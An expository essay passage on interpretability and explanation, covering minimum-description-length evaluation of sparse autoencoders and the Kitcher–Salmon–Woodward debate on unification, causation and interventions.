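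However, Wilkenfeld is willing to grant that if someone asks why an event happened, only causal information will answer the question. "Why did the model answer Austin?" is a question of this kind, so even under his theory a good answer may have to give causes. The compression standard is easier to defend for questions about what an activation contains or how a large set of activations is organised.

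His view is close to Philip Kitcher's unificationist account of explanation, though he doesn't require understanding to take the form of arguments. *Compressing Graphs*, a later paper, combines his idea with the view that understanding something means grasping how its parts fit together.

### Sending activations to a friend

Ayonrinde and colleagues brought MDL to sparse autoencoders in 2024. Their scheme for sending activations to a friend has four steps:

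1. The sender and receiver agree on a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the error.
2. The sender runs the SAE's encoder on each activation and sends the resulting code $z$, which lists the active dictionary entries and their strengths.
3. The sender also sends the decoder, once.
4. The receiver uses the decoder to rebuild each activation.

The description length is the number of bits in all the codes plus the number in the decoder. The encoder isn't counted because the receiver doesn't need it. Among SAEs that stay within $\varepsilon$, the best is the one with the smallest total. With enough activations, the codes take up nearly all of the message, so the paper then omits the decoder.

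If an SAE has $D$ dictionary entries and uses $L_0$ of them for an activation, the length of the code is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

It takes $\log_2 D$ bits to say which of the $D$ dictionary entries is active and $B$ bits to say how strongly. Researchers usually train SAEs to make $L_0$, the number of active entries, small, which tends to require a larger dictionary. Eventually the extra bits needed to name each active entry outweigh the saving from having fewer of them.

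Short codes are not enough for Ayonrinde and colleagues. They also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together is the sum of their separate explanations:

$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

With 25,000 features there are about 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to check how the features in each pair interact. An ordinary SAE makes this unnecessary because its decoder just adds up one vector for each active feature, so a reader can interpret each feature separately. A non-linear decoder might allow shorter codes, but then a reader might not be able to interpret one feature without knowing the values of the others.

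The paper also claims that independent additivity lets us understand the effect of an intervention on one feature without considering the others, but this doesn't follow. In a network that solves hierarchical equality, the features for "left pair equal" and "right pair equal" could each have their own direction, and the activation could be their exact sum. But changing the left feature from equal to unequal turns the answer from False to True when the right pair is unequal, and from True to False when it is equal. The effect depends on the right feature because the later layers are non-linear.

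### The GPT-2 figures

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply their bound to the published GPT-2 SAE to show that SAEs compress. This SAE uses 65 of its 25,000 entries for each token. They allow $B = 7$ bits per number. Each entry used takes 14.6 bits to name and 7 bits for its value, so the code takes $65 \times 21.6 \approx 1{,}405$ bits. Sending the raw activation at the same precision takes $768 \times 7 = 5{,}376$ bits.

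The paper's third code gives each possible text of 128 tokens its own dictionary entry, so only one entry is ever active. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the dictionary has $50{,}257^{128}$ entries. Identifying the active entry takes $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 1{,}999$ bits, and its strength takes another 7. The bound is therefore 2,006 bits, but the paper gives 13,993. That figure equals $7 \times 1{,}999$, so it appears to come from multiplying the two terms, which the formula adds.

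| Code | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 numbers | none | 5,376 |
| One entry per possible text | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 2,006 (the paper prints 13,993) |

The SAE still has the shortest code, but the memorising code is 1.4 times as long instead of 10 times. With the corrected figure, the memorising code is also much shorter than the code for sending the raw activations.

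Memorisation looks even better if the dictionary has entries only for activations in the dataset. With a billion of them, naming one takes just 30 bits, so this code is much shorter than the SAE's if the decoder isn't counted. But the decoder would have to contain a billion activations at 5,376 bits each, so nothing has been compressed. The term $L(H)$ counts the decoder's bits, which make up almost all of memorisation's description length. The SAE's dictionary has $25{,}000 \times 768$ numbers and takes about 134 million bits, which adds only 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens.

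There is a bigger problem with the comparison to raw activations. The SAE loses 7% of the variance, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair. Rate-distortion theory, which studies the shortest codes possible for a given amount of error, lets us estimate how unfair. A code that may lose 7% of the variance across 768 numbers needs at most

$$768 \times \tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.07} \approx 1{,}473 \text{ bits}$$

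on average, which is close to the SAE's figure. This worst case assumes that the variance is spread evenly. In GPT-2's middle layers, Salfati's eight directions hold about 95% of it, and sending eight numbers at 7 bits each would take only 56 bits. If the two variance figures are comparable, this code is 25 times shorter than the SAE's and at least as accurate, and it satisfies independent additivity because its decoder only adds eight vectors.

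Salfati showed that it also ruins the model's predictions. The case for the SAE as a good short description therefore depends on measuring error in the model's output. The MDL-SAE paper allows this but does not do it in its GPT-2 comparison.

### Strokes from handwritten digits

The paper's main experiment uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active entries, and kept the settings that gave the same error on test images. They reduced the precision of the numbers as far as they could without adding much error, to about 5 bits each. Then they calculated the length of the codes from how often each feature took each value.

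Narrow SAEs with many active features had long codes because they had to encode many numbers. Their features looked like small fragments or dots that could belong to almost any digit. Very wide SAEs with few active features also had long codes, because naming each feature took more bits, and their features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The shortest codes came from SAEs in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits can share.

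The most intuitive evidence for the compression standard is that the SAEs learned strokes without being trained to find them. A person asked to describe handwriting briefly would probably mention strokes too. Counting the dictionary in the description length would strengthen the result, because it would add the most bits to the widest SAEs. At 5 bits per number, every 1,000 dictionary entries add about 65 bits per image when spread across MNIST's 60,000 training images.

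However, the researchers trained these SAEs on the images themselves, with no other network involved. The result shows that the shortest code for a dataset can consist of parts that people recognise, but it can't show that a network which reads digits uses those parts.

### When the sparsest code is not the shortest

Larger SAEs often split one feature into several. Earlier researchers found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Training for sparsity encourages this, as Ayonrinde and colleagues show with two features $A$ and $B$ that are either on or off. An SAE can have one entry for each feature and use both when $A$ and $B$ occur together. Or it can have three entries, for "$A$ only", "$B$ only" and "both", of which at most one is active at a time. Both SAEs rebuild the activation equally well.

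Under independent additivity, each entry needs its own code. An entry that is active with probability $p$ costs on average

$$\mathcal H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose $A$ and $B$ each occur with probability 0.1. Describing them without splitting takes $2\mathcal H(0.1) \approx 0.94$ bits, however often they occur together. If they are independent, they co-occur with probability 0.01, and describing them with splitting takes $2\mathcal H(0.09) + \mathcal H(0.01) \approx 0.95$ bits. If they co-occur with probability 0.09, splitting reduces the description to $2\mathcal H(0.01) + \mathcal H(0.09) \approx 0.60$ bits.

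| Probability that $A$ and $B$ co-occur | Average active entries, unsplit | Average active entries, split | Bits, unsplit | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Splitting always reduces the number of active entries, so a sparsity penalty always favours it, but description length favours it only when the features occur together often enough. For these probabilities, the threshold is a co-occurrence probability of about 0.025, when a quarter of the appearances of $A$ also include $B$. This is fairly low, so MDL would reduce feature splitting without eliminating it.

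Much of the saving comes from how the code represents the two original features. If the sender first says whether $A$ is present and then encodes $B$ using a code that depends on the answer, describing the two features takes about 0.60 bits in the second case, with no third entry. So whether splitting is better under MDL depends on whether the code is allowed to use the relation between features.

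The paper proposes a code of this type for concepts that form a hierarchy. Suppose half of all inputs involve an animal and half of those animals are birds. A normal SAE might use separate entries for "bird" and "other animal", which takes $2\mathcal H(0.25) \approx 1.62$ bits. Sending "animal" first, then "bird" only when there is an animal, takes $\mathcal H(0.5) + 0.5\,\mathcal H(0.5) = 1.5$ bits. But this second code has more active entries on average, 0.75 instead of 0.5, so someone selecting for sparsity would reject it.

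### Short codes can mix concepts

An entry for "both $A$ and $B$" is less of a concern when the dictionary also has separate entries for $A$ and $B$, but in a small dictionary it may replace them. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this in a toy model where they know the true concepts. Each concept is either present or absent and has its own direction, at right angles to the others. They measure description length by the number of active entries and error by squared distance.

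One of their cases has three concepts $i$, $j$ and $k$, but only two dictionary entries. The SAE could represent $j$ and $k$ and leave out $i$, or it could represent $k$ and the sum of $i$ and $j$. If both entries can be active at once, the second option has a lower error exactly when $j$ appears with $i$ more often than without it. For example, if $i$ and $j$ each have probability 0.1 and co-occur with probability 0.09, leaving out $i$ gives an average error of 0.1, while representing the sum gives 0.02.

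So in this toy model, the best short and accurate description contains an entry that doesn't correspond to any single concept. More training won't fix this, because the mixture is the best solution to the problem the SAE is trained on. Mencattini and colleagues prove more generally that requiring each entry to match a single concept never improves the best trade-off between sparsity and error, and sometimes makes it worse. They state that their strongest results depend on the simplified setting and do not describe real SAEs exactly.

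The conflict is serious for anyone who expects MDL to produce readable features automatically, but a mixed entry isn't always a mistake. The mixture may be the right unit for explaining what a network does if the later layers always respond to $i$ and $j$ together, but it is the wrong unit if they respond to each separately. Co-occurrence in the data can't show which is the case, but intervening on $i$ alone could.

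Mencattini and colleagues also used their theory to check nine common SAE metrics on the language model Gemma. None clearly tracked the predicted trade-off. AutoInterp, in which a language model judges how interpretable the features are, moved opposite to the prediction in 89% of the relevant comparisons between SAEs with one common design. This evidence against the metrics is weaker than it seems, because even a perfect measure of mixing could fail the check. The theorem applies to the least mixed SAE possible at each level of sparsity and error, and trained SAEs may be more mixed than that.

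### Testing the shape of a concept

A normal SAE gives each dictionary entry a single direction, but some concepts may need more. For example, the orientation of a curve is circular, so it needs two dimensions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used MDL to investigate how many dimensions each entry should have. They grouped directions in DINOv3, an image model, into blocks that are active or inactive together.

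Reconstruction scores couldn't answer the question, because adding directions to a block always improved them. The researchers instead added up four costs:

$$L_\delta = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(\text{code}) + L_\delta(\text{residual}) + \frac{1}{N}L(\text{dictionary}).$$

Here $G$ is the number of blocks, $k$ is the number active, $N$ is the number of activations and $\delta$ is the error allowed. The first term is the description length needed to specify which blocks are active. The third is the length needed to encode whatever the blocks fail to reconstruct, so every method is compared at the same error. Together, the third term and the dictionary term fix both gaps in the GPT-2 comparison.

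Blocks save bits mainly on the first term. Suppose 16 of 8,192 blocks are active and each has three directions. Naming the active blocks takes about 164 bits. An SAE with the same 24,576 directions that can activate any 48 of them needs about 497 bits to name its active set.

In one of the three designs, where the directions in each block are at right angles, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest description, and larger blocks used only about three dimensions on average. In another design, the best size ranged from one to three, and a block of one direction is just an SAE entry. So the evidence for multi-dimensional concepts in DINOv3 is good, but it depends partly on how researchers build the blocks. The description lengths are also estimates, calculated from the variances of the codes and errors rather than measured by encoding actual messages.

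Fel and colleagues chose the allowed error by rounding DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely until simple classifiers using them began to do worse. Keeping 80% of the variance was enough for classifying images, while judging depth needed about 90%. This ties the allowed error to something people use the activations for. But another kind of error of the same size could do more harm, because rounding spreads its errors across many directions, while a dictionary could miss the one direction that a task needs.

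The paper's many co-authors include Pearce and Sharkey, who helped introduce MDL-SAEs, and Geiger and Icard, who helped develop causal abstraction. So at least some of the researchers who developed causal abstraction are evidently willing to use description length to choose between dictionaries.

### What the explanation compresses

People who call an explanation of a network "short" may be referring to the length of a description of the activations, the input-output behaviour, the mechanism or the alignment map. These lengths can differ greatly for the same explanation.

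SAEs compress activations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the number of bits needed for an SAE's codes to measure how concisely it explains them. In the earlier network with activation $(u, v)$ and output $v$, most of the bits in an accurate description of the activations would describe $u$.

A description of that network's input-output behaviour would not mention $u$. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) separates these two problems mathematically. A network layer should keep as little information about its input as it can while limiting the error in the output. An SAE should use as little activity as it can while limiting the error in the activation. If a layer solved its problem perfectly, it would carry no information that later layers ignore, so a summary would not waste bits on an idle $u$. This is perhaps the best reason to expect the compression and causal standards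 to agree, but Quemy's results suggest that GPT-2 small is far from this ideal.

A short description of a network's behaviour may not explain how the network produces it. For hierarchical equality with 100 possible objects, a table of answers takes 100 million bits, while the formula $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$ fits on one line. The formula is an excellent compression of what the network does, but it is just as accurate for a network that has memorised the table.

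The length of the mechanism depends on how the network computes its answers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tries to minimise this length by splitting a network's weights into components, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. A memorised table and a pair of equality checks would have very different lengths under this measure. Researchers have also linked mechanism length to how short a proof about the network's performance can be.

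The interchange-intervention test does not count the length of the alignment map. In GPT-2 small, naming one of the 768 numbers in an activation takes about 10 bits. Specifying an arbitrary direction takes 767 numbers, or roughly 5,400 bits at 7 bits each, and a map that is a large neural network could take millions of bits. A causal explanation with three variables may look short only because most of its content is in the map.

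Counting these bits would discourage researchers from using an enormous map to make a simple algorithm appear to fit a network. But a limit on length would not exclude short misleading maps, such as the non-linear map that let an idle variable pass the interchange test with only one multiplication, $D_1 \times D_2$.

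## Salmon and Kitcher on causes and unification

Wilkenfeld's theory of understanding resembles an older theory, the unificationist account of scientific explanation that Philip Kitcher proposed in 1981. On this account, we explain something by deriving it using one of a small stock of argument patterns that together cover as much as possible. Its main rival is the causal-mechanical account, which Wesley Salmon set out in his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*. Salmon held that to explain an event is to show the causal processes and interactions that produced it.

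### Three arguments that don't explain

Both accounts are responses to the failure of an earlier one. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes what is being explained and whose premises include at least one law of nature. Many textbook explanations fit this definition, such as the proof that a projectile on flat ground goes furthest when launched at 45 degrees. But critics found arguments that meet these conditions and explain nothing.

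One concerns a flagpole. If the pole has height $h$ and the sun is at elevation $\theta$, the length of the shadow is

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = s\tan\theta.$$

We can use a law of optics to derive the shadow's length from the pole's height, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can use the same law to derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, but this doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

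Storms regularly follow a sharp fall in a barometer's reading, so we can derive the storm from the reading and the regularity. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

In the third case, a magician "hexes" some table salt by waving his hands over it. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so we can derive from this generalisation that the magician's salt will dissolve. The hexing is irrelevant, since ordinary salt dissolves too.

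The obvious repair is to require that explanations cite causes. Kitcher's 1989 essay *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* describes why Hempel didn't do this. Hempel was an empiricist, and empiricists since David Hume have worried that we observe one event following another but never observe one causing the other. Anyone who uses causes to define explanation therefore has to say how we know about them. Salmon tried to do this, while Kitcher tried to solve the three cases without assuming any causal knowledge.

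### Processes that carry marks

Salmon first hoped to define causation using statistics. For example, hexing salt does not change the probability that it dissolves, and once we know the air pressure, a barometer's reading does not change the probability of a storm. But Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, recalls that by about 1980 he no longer thought statistical concepts would be enough, and he turned to the physical connections between events.

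Salmon calls something a process if it lasts through time and keeps some of its characteristics, as a ball in flight, a beam of light and a moving shadow all do. He distinguishes causal processes, which can carry energy and information from one place to another, from pseudo-processes, such as shadows, which can't.

Salmon distinguishes causal processes from pseudo-processes by asking whether they can transmit a mark. If a beam of white light passes through red glass, it turns red and stays red, so the beam is a causal process. If a rotating lamp sweeps a spot of white light along a wall, a piece of red glass fixed to the wall will redden the spot as it passes, but the spot will be white again as soon as it moves on. Nothing we do to the spot at one place carries over to the next, so the spot is a pseudo-process.

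When two processes meet, they have a causal interaction if both change in ways that persist after they part. Colliding billiard balls interact because each moves off in a new direction, but crossing beams of light don't, because each continues unchanged.

These ideas fit many explanations. We can explain why a window broke, for example, by describing an interaction between a bat and a ball, the ball's flight, and a second interaction between the ball and the glass. They also work for the flagpole, because light travels past the pole to the ground, but no process runs from the shadow back to the pole to fix its height. Salmon didn't require causes to be deterministic. When a photon hits an electron, the laws of physics give only probabilities for the angles at which they separate, but the collision is still a causal interaction.

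Woodward, in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, judged Salmon's book the most interesting general treatment of the subject since Hempel's.

### Argument patterns

Kitcher developed his account from a 1974 proposal by Michael Friedman. Friedman thought science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent assumptions we have to accept. Newton's theory, for example, replaces separate laws for planets and falling bodies with a single set of laws for both.

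The difficulty is counting the assumptions. As Salmon points out, we can split Newton's law of gravitation into one law for pairs of astronomical bodies, one for pairs of smaller bodies, and one for mixed pairs. The motions of the planets support the first, torsion-balance experiments support the second, and falling apples support the third. We can split almost any law this way, so the number of laws in a theory depends on how we write it down.

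Kitcher counts patterns of argument instead. A pattern has three parts:

- a schematic argument, which is a series of sentences with letters in place of some of the words
- filling instructions, which say what may replace each letter
- a classification, which says which sentences are premises and how the others follow from them

One of his examples is Gregor Mendel's way of predicting how traits pass from parents to offspring. Slightly shortened, the schematic argument is:

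1. There are two alleles (versions of a gene), $A$ and $a$, and $A$ is dominant.
2. Individuals with $AA$ or $Aa$ have trait $P$, and individuals with $aa$ have trait $P'$.
3. The parents have the allele pairs $G_1$ and $G_2$.
4. A parent passes on each of its two alleles with probability ½.
5. So the expected distribution of allele pairs among the offspring is $D$.
6. So the expected distribution of traits among the offspring is $E$.

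The filling instructions are to replace $A$ and $a$ with the names of alleles, $P$ and $P'$ with the names of traits, and so on. In the classification, the first four sentences are premises, the fifth follows from the third and fourth by probability theory, and the sixth follows from the second and fifth.

Suppose that $R$ gives a plant red flowers, $r$ gives it white ones, and both parents have $Rr$. The offspring will be $RR$, $Rr$ and $rr$ in the expected proportions ¼, ½ and ¼, so three quarters should have red flowers. The same six sentences, with different names, give the expected proportions for any other trait that works this way. Kitcher thinks that learning a theory largely means learning its patterns, which is why students who have memorised all its laws may still be unable to do textbook exercises.

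Patterns differ in stringency, which is how much they restrict the arguments that fit them. Mendel's pattern is stringent, since its arguments must all be about alleles and traits and follow the same steps. The pattern "$\alpha$, therefore $\alpha$", where $\alpha$ can be any accepted statement, is at the other extreme. It yields every accepted statement as a conclusion, so if we counted only patterns and conclusions, it would be the best explanation of everything. Kitcher noticed this problem in 1981 and answered that the pattern restricts its arguments so little that they have nothing interesting in common.

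### The best systematisation of accepted beliefs

Kitcher judges explanations collectively. He starts with the set $K$ of all statements that scientists accept, and considers different sets of derivations of some of these statements from others. He calls each set of derivations a systematisation of $K$. The best one is the explanatory store, $E(K)$, and an argument is an acceptable explanation if it belongs to this store.

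A systematisation is better if it has more conclusions, if it uses fewer patterns and if those patterns are more stringent. It must also use its patterns consistently. Someone who accepts a derivation of the orbit of Mars can't reject a derivation of the orbit of Venus that fits the same pattern and has premises they believe.

Kitcher doesn't say how to weigh the three criteria against each other, whereas MDL measures everything in bits. He ranks one systematisation above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When each has its own advantages, he hopes scientists can find a third that combines them, but he admits he doesn't know whether they always can.

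### How Kitcher handles the flagpole and the salt

Scientists explain the sizes of things by describing how they began and what has happened to them since. A flagpole is ten metres tall because someone designed it that way and nothing has changed its height. More complicated versions of this pattern apply to organisms, mountain ranges and stars.

Suppose we also accept derivations of heights from shadows. If we keep the usual pattern, the extra one gives us no new conclusions, because we could already derive the heights. If we drop the usual pattern, we can no longer derive the sizes of things in the dark, which have no shadows. Either way, our systematisation is worse, so derivations of heights from shadows don't explain the heights.

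A more stubborn opponent might derive an unlit tower's height from its disposition to cast a shadow if lit. Kitcher applies this idea to other objects, which would need strange dispositions. Transparent glass would need a disposition to cast a shadow after being painted, an embryo's gut to cast a shadow after being unrolled, and DNA molecules to produce a certain pattern on a special surface after being coated and irradiated.

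He replies that these dispositions have nothing in common except that the opponent has put them in the same list. A pattern that covers all of them is really many patterns joined by "or". To rule out such patterns, he requires patterns to use only projectable predicates, Nelson Goodman's term for predicates that let us generalise from observed cases to new ones. For instance, seeing many samples of copper conduct electricity gives us reason to expect the next sample to conduct.

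Kitcher treats the hexed salt similarly. Chemists derive the dissolving of salt from the structure of salt and water molecules, and this pattern covers hexed and unhexed salt alike. A pattern that mentions hexing covers less if we use it in place of this one, and adds nothing if we use it alongside it. An opponent could point out that all salt is "hexable", meaning that a magician could hex it, and put this word into every chemical derivation. The derivations would then have as many conclusions as before, but none of them would need the word, so Kitcher removes it for simplicity.

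The same reasoning rules out explaining a storm by a barometer reading. Storms also happen where there are no barometers, and we can derive both storms and barometer readings from atmospheric conditions.

These replies depend heavily on the ban on artificial predicates. Without it, the stubborn opponent could match the usual pattern conclusion for conclusion. Which predicates count as projectable depends on the language scientists use, and Kitcher wants to let scientists change their language when doing so would unify their beliefs. To stop opponents from exploiting this, he adds that a change is legitimate only if there are no strong existing arguments against it. So his test of unification works only with further judgments about which similarities are real.

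### Causal order from explanatory order

Kitcher claims that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation", which is much stronger than saying that unification is a good guide to causes. On this view, we regard the shadow as depending on the flagpole because our best systematisation derives shadows from the objects that cast them, and without such an order among our derivations there would be no causal order for us to find.

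People absorb their causal beliefs as children, partly by learning to talk, so they can judge that a ball broke a window without first working out the best systematisation of science. According to Kitcher, those beliefs come from earlier generations' attempts to organise what they knew.

Kitcher's best evidence that explanatory order doesn't depend on causes comes from mathematics. A group is a set with an operation, such as addition, that satisfies certain axioms. The usual axioms say that the operation is associative, that there is an identity element (0, for addition) and that every element has an inverse. From these we can prove that "division" never has more than one answer. For finite sets, we can also start with unique division and prove that there is an identity and that every element has an inverse.

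Mathematicians treat the usual axioms as more basic, and Kitcher thinks this is the flagpole problem again, because we can derive each fact from the other but only one derivation explains. Generality can account for the difference, but causes can't, because nothing in a group causes anything. The usual axioms also yield unique division for infinite groups, but the reverse derivation fails for infinite sets. The positive whole numbers under addition, for example, have unique "division" (here, subtraction) wherever it is possible, but no identity or inverses.

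Kitcher also describes cases where we don't want to know an event's causal history. Suppose that for a century a city's hospitals record about 1.04 boys born for every girl. The complete causal history would cover every conception and pregnancy. A better explanation is that natural selection favours equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age, and more boys than girls die before then. This explanation still cites natural selection as a cause, but it explains the ratio by showing what the city shares with other large human populations.

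David Lewis asked what would follow if the world's basic causes were a disorderly collection, since the most unified set of derivations could then leave some of them out. Kitcher answers that there are no causal facts independent of our search for order. He defines a correct explanation as one that would belong to the explanatory store if science continued indefinitely under rational principles, which include the search for unity. On this view, the world might still be messy, because even the best store might need many patterns, but it can't contain a cause that the final store omits.

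This answer is consistent, but many people would find its implications unacceptable. Salmon could say that scientists who had followed every rational principle forever might still have missed a cause, but Kitcher has to say that this idea makes no sense.

### Objections from Barnes and Woodward

Eric Barnes objected in 1992 that Kitcher's reply about flagpoles doesn't cover every asymmetry. Newton's laws let us derive the planets' positions next year from their positions and velocities today, but they also let us derive today's positions from next year's positions and velocities. The backward pattern of derivation yields the same kinds of conclusion as the forward one, is just as stringent, and is still only one pattern. But nobody thinks that the position of Mars next year explains its position today.

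A defender of Kitcher could reply that the forward pattern, which derives later states from earlier ones, may cover more of science as a whole. We can derive a puddle from an ice cube and a warm room, but we can't derive the ice cube's shape from the puddle alone. However, this reply makes the direction of explanation for planets depend on facts about ice cubes, which is hard to believe. Even in a universe that contained only planets, Mars would still move because of its earlier state.

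James Woodward argues that unification takes many forms, some of which have little to do with explanation. If we know that an animal is a mammal, we can derive that it has a backbone, a heart and lungs. Biological classification lets us make many derivations like this using few patterns, but being classified as a mammal doesn't explain why an animal has a heart. Kitcher can reply that evolutionary and developmental biology unify these facts better. That may be true, but then we would have to compare whole systems of belief to tell that the classification isn't an explanation, and we seem able to tell this without any such comparison.

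Woodward also objects that Kitcher's theory is winner-takes-all. If only derivations in the best systematisation count as explanations, a slightly less unified theory explains nothing. But it seems more natural to say that Galileo's law of falling bodies explains something and Newton's theory explains more.

A further objection is that small children discover what causes what by pushing, dropping and pulling things, long before they have learned much of their community's science. If they can learn about causes this way, causal knowledge doesn't seem to depend on a systematisation of beliefs.

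### The chalk on the billiard ball

Unification, Kitcher's criterion for explanation, may fail to pick out the causes. On Salmon's account, causal connections are almost everywhere, and the account has no criterion for which ones matter.

Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, uses billiards to show that knowing the causal processes and interactions isn't enough to tell us which property was relevant. When a player strikes a ball, the cue leaves a chalk mark on it, and the ball carries the mark across the table, as Salmon's test for a causal process requires. The ball also carries momentum from the cue. The momentum explains where the ball goes and the chalk doesn't, but both came from the same interaction and travelled along the same process.

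Salmon introduced causes partly to exclude irrelevant factors such as hexing. But the magician's hands disturb the air above the salt, and the air touches the salt, so causal processes connect the hexing to the salt. In 1994 Salmon revised his theory, drawing on Phil Dowe's work to replace marks with conserved quantities such as energy and momentum. Hitchcock argued that the revision has the same problem, which seems right because chalk also has mass and energy.

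Kitcher had made a similar point in 1989. Suppose a gust of wind cools a window, and later a ball breaks it. The window is a causal process that runs from the gust to the break, with an interaction at each end, but the gust didn't break the window. To rule out the gust as a cause, we have to say that the window would have broken without the gust but not without the ball.

These are counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened under different conditions. Kitcher concluded that Salmon's theory depends mainly on them. The theory already needed them to define a mark, which is a change from how the process would otherwise have continued.

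Marks also fail to separate real processes from shadows. Kitcher imagines a vehicle sliding across an ice rink on skis. Someone throws an object that lands on the edge of the vehicle's shadow and slides along at the same speed. The object distorts the shadow, and the distortion lasts without further intervention, so the shadow seems to carry a mark.

### Interventions

If causal claims depend on counterfactuals, we need a way to find out which counterfactuals are true. Salmon suggested controlled experiments, and Kitcher replied with an example that shows how much this leaves open. Two billiard balls roll across a transparent table lit from above. They collide, and ball B changes direction. At the same moment, their shadows cross on the floor, and B's shadow changes direction. We want to say that the collision changed B's path, but that the crossing of the shadows didn't change the path of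 B's shadow.

| Experiment | What the experimenter does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| I | Rolls the balls so that they don't meet | Neither B nor its shadow changes direction |
| II | Lets the balls collide, but lights the floor from below so that A's shadow disappears | B's shadow still changes direction |
| III | Removes ball A, but gives B an equal push at the right moment | B still changes direction |

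If Experiment I were a fair test of the shadows, it would suggest that they interact, because they change direction only when they cross. If Experiment III were a fair test of the balls, it would suggest that A has no effect on B. Salmon said that Experiment II is the right test for the shadows. Kitcher agreed, but wanted to know what makes it right without relying on what we already believe about causes.

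Woodward's interventionism, which he set out at length in 2003, gives a general account of which experiment is the right test of whether $X$ causes $Y$. The experiment must intervene on $X$ in a way that overrides $X$'s usual causes, affects $Y$ only through $X$, if at all, and is not correlated with anything that affects $Y$ by another route. $X$ causes $Y$ exactly when some such intervention would change $Y$ or its probability in at least some background conditions.

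Experiment II is an intervention on the shadows' crossing, because it changes the crossing and nothing else that affects B's shadow. Experiment I is not, because stopping the balls from colliding also changes B's path, which controls B's shadow. Experiment III isn't an intervention on the collision, because the extra push affects B directly.

Wiping the chalk off without disturbing the ball wouldn't change where the ball goes, but changing its momentum would. The chalk does explain a blue smear on the cushion, because wiping it off would have prevented the smear. So relevance is a relation between a particular property and a particular effect, and a process that connects two events can't establish it for all of their properties at once.

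The original three cases work the same way:

- Lengthening the flagpole lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a differently placed lamp leaves the pole as it was.
- Forcing the barometer's needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm.
- Hexing half the salt makes no difference to which half dissolves.

On Woodward's view, one explanation can be better than another because it lets us correctly answer more questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Galileo's law lets us answer some of these questions about a falling body, and Newton's laws let us answer more.

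Interventionism doesn't give Kitcher everything he asked for. The definition of an intervention mentions causes, so it can't explain how someone with no causal knowledge could acquire any. Woodward accepts that his theory doesn't reduce causation to something else. He argues that it isn't viciously circular, because testing whether $X$ causes $Y$ requires knowing other causal facts, but not that one. The theory also doesn't directly apply to the mathematical examples, since nobody can intervene on whether a group has inverses.

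### Reading causal direction from description length

Kitcher's claim that causal order comes from the most economical arrangement of our beliefs has a loose mathematical counterpart. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) asked whether description lengths could reveal the direction of causation.

Statisticians often represent causes as a graph with arrows from each cause to its direct effects. Under the ordinary causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes (its parents in the graph), we can learn nothing more about it from other variables, except those it affects. Researchers can use this to rule out graphs that don't fit the correlations in their data, but several graphs often remain, known as a Markov equivalence class. If there are only two variables, $X$ and $Y$, and they are correlated, "$X$ causes $Y$" and "$Y$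 causes $X$" fit equally well.

The algorithmic version replaces probabilities with Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. For strings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ connected by a causal graph, the algorithmic Markov condition says that

$$K(x_1, \dots, x_n) \overset{+}{=} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\big(x_j \mid pa_j^{*}\big),$$

where $pa_j^{*}$ is the shortest program for the parents of $x_j$, and the plus sign means that the two sides may differ by a constant that doesn't depend on the strings. So the shortest description of everything consists of separate descriptions of each thing given its causes.

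The condition is about individual objects, so it doesn't require a large sample. For example, if two long texts are almost identical, describing them together takes far fewer bits than describing them separately. This difference calls for a causal explanation, such as copying or a common source.

However, the condition can't tell us who copied from whom. Kolmogorov complexity has a property called symmetry of information:

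$$K(x) + K(y \mid x^{*}) \overset{+}{=} K(y) + K(x \mid y^{*}).$$

Describing $x$ and then $y$ takes the same number of bits as describing $y$ and then $x$. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) notes that the condition therefore identifies only the Markov equivalence class, as the statistical version does.

To infer the direction of causation, Janzing and Schölkopf add the postulate that if $X$ causes $Y$, the distribution of the cause, $P(X)$, and the mechanism that produces the effect, $P(Y \mid X)$, contain no information about each other. For a solar panel, the amount of sunlight is the cause and the power is the effect. Moving the panel into the shade doesn't change how its cells convert sunlight, and fitting better cells doesn't change how much sunlight reaches the panel.

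If the cause and the mechanism share no information, there is no shorter way to describe the pair than to describe each separately. Together they determine the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, so

$$K\big(P(X)\big) + K\big(P(Y \mid X)\big) \overset{+}{=} K\big(P(X, Y)\big).$$

The opposite factorisation, into $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$, also determines the joint distribution, so its total length can't be smaller (again up to a constant). It may be larger, because these two pieces might share information. The rule is therefore to choose the direction with the shorter total description.

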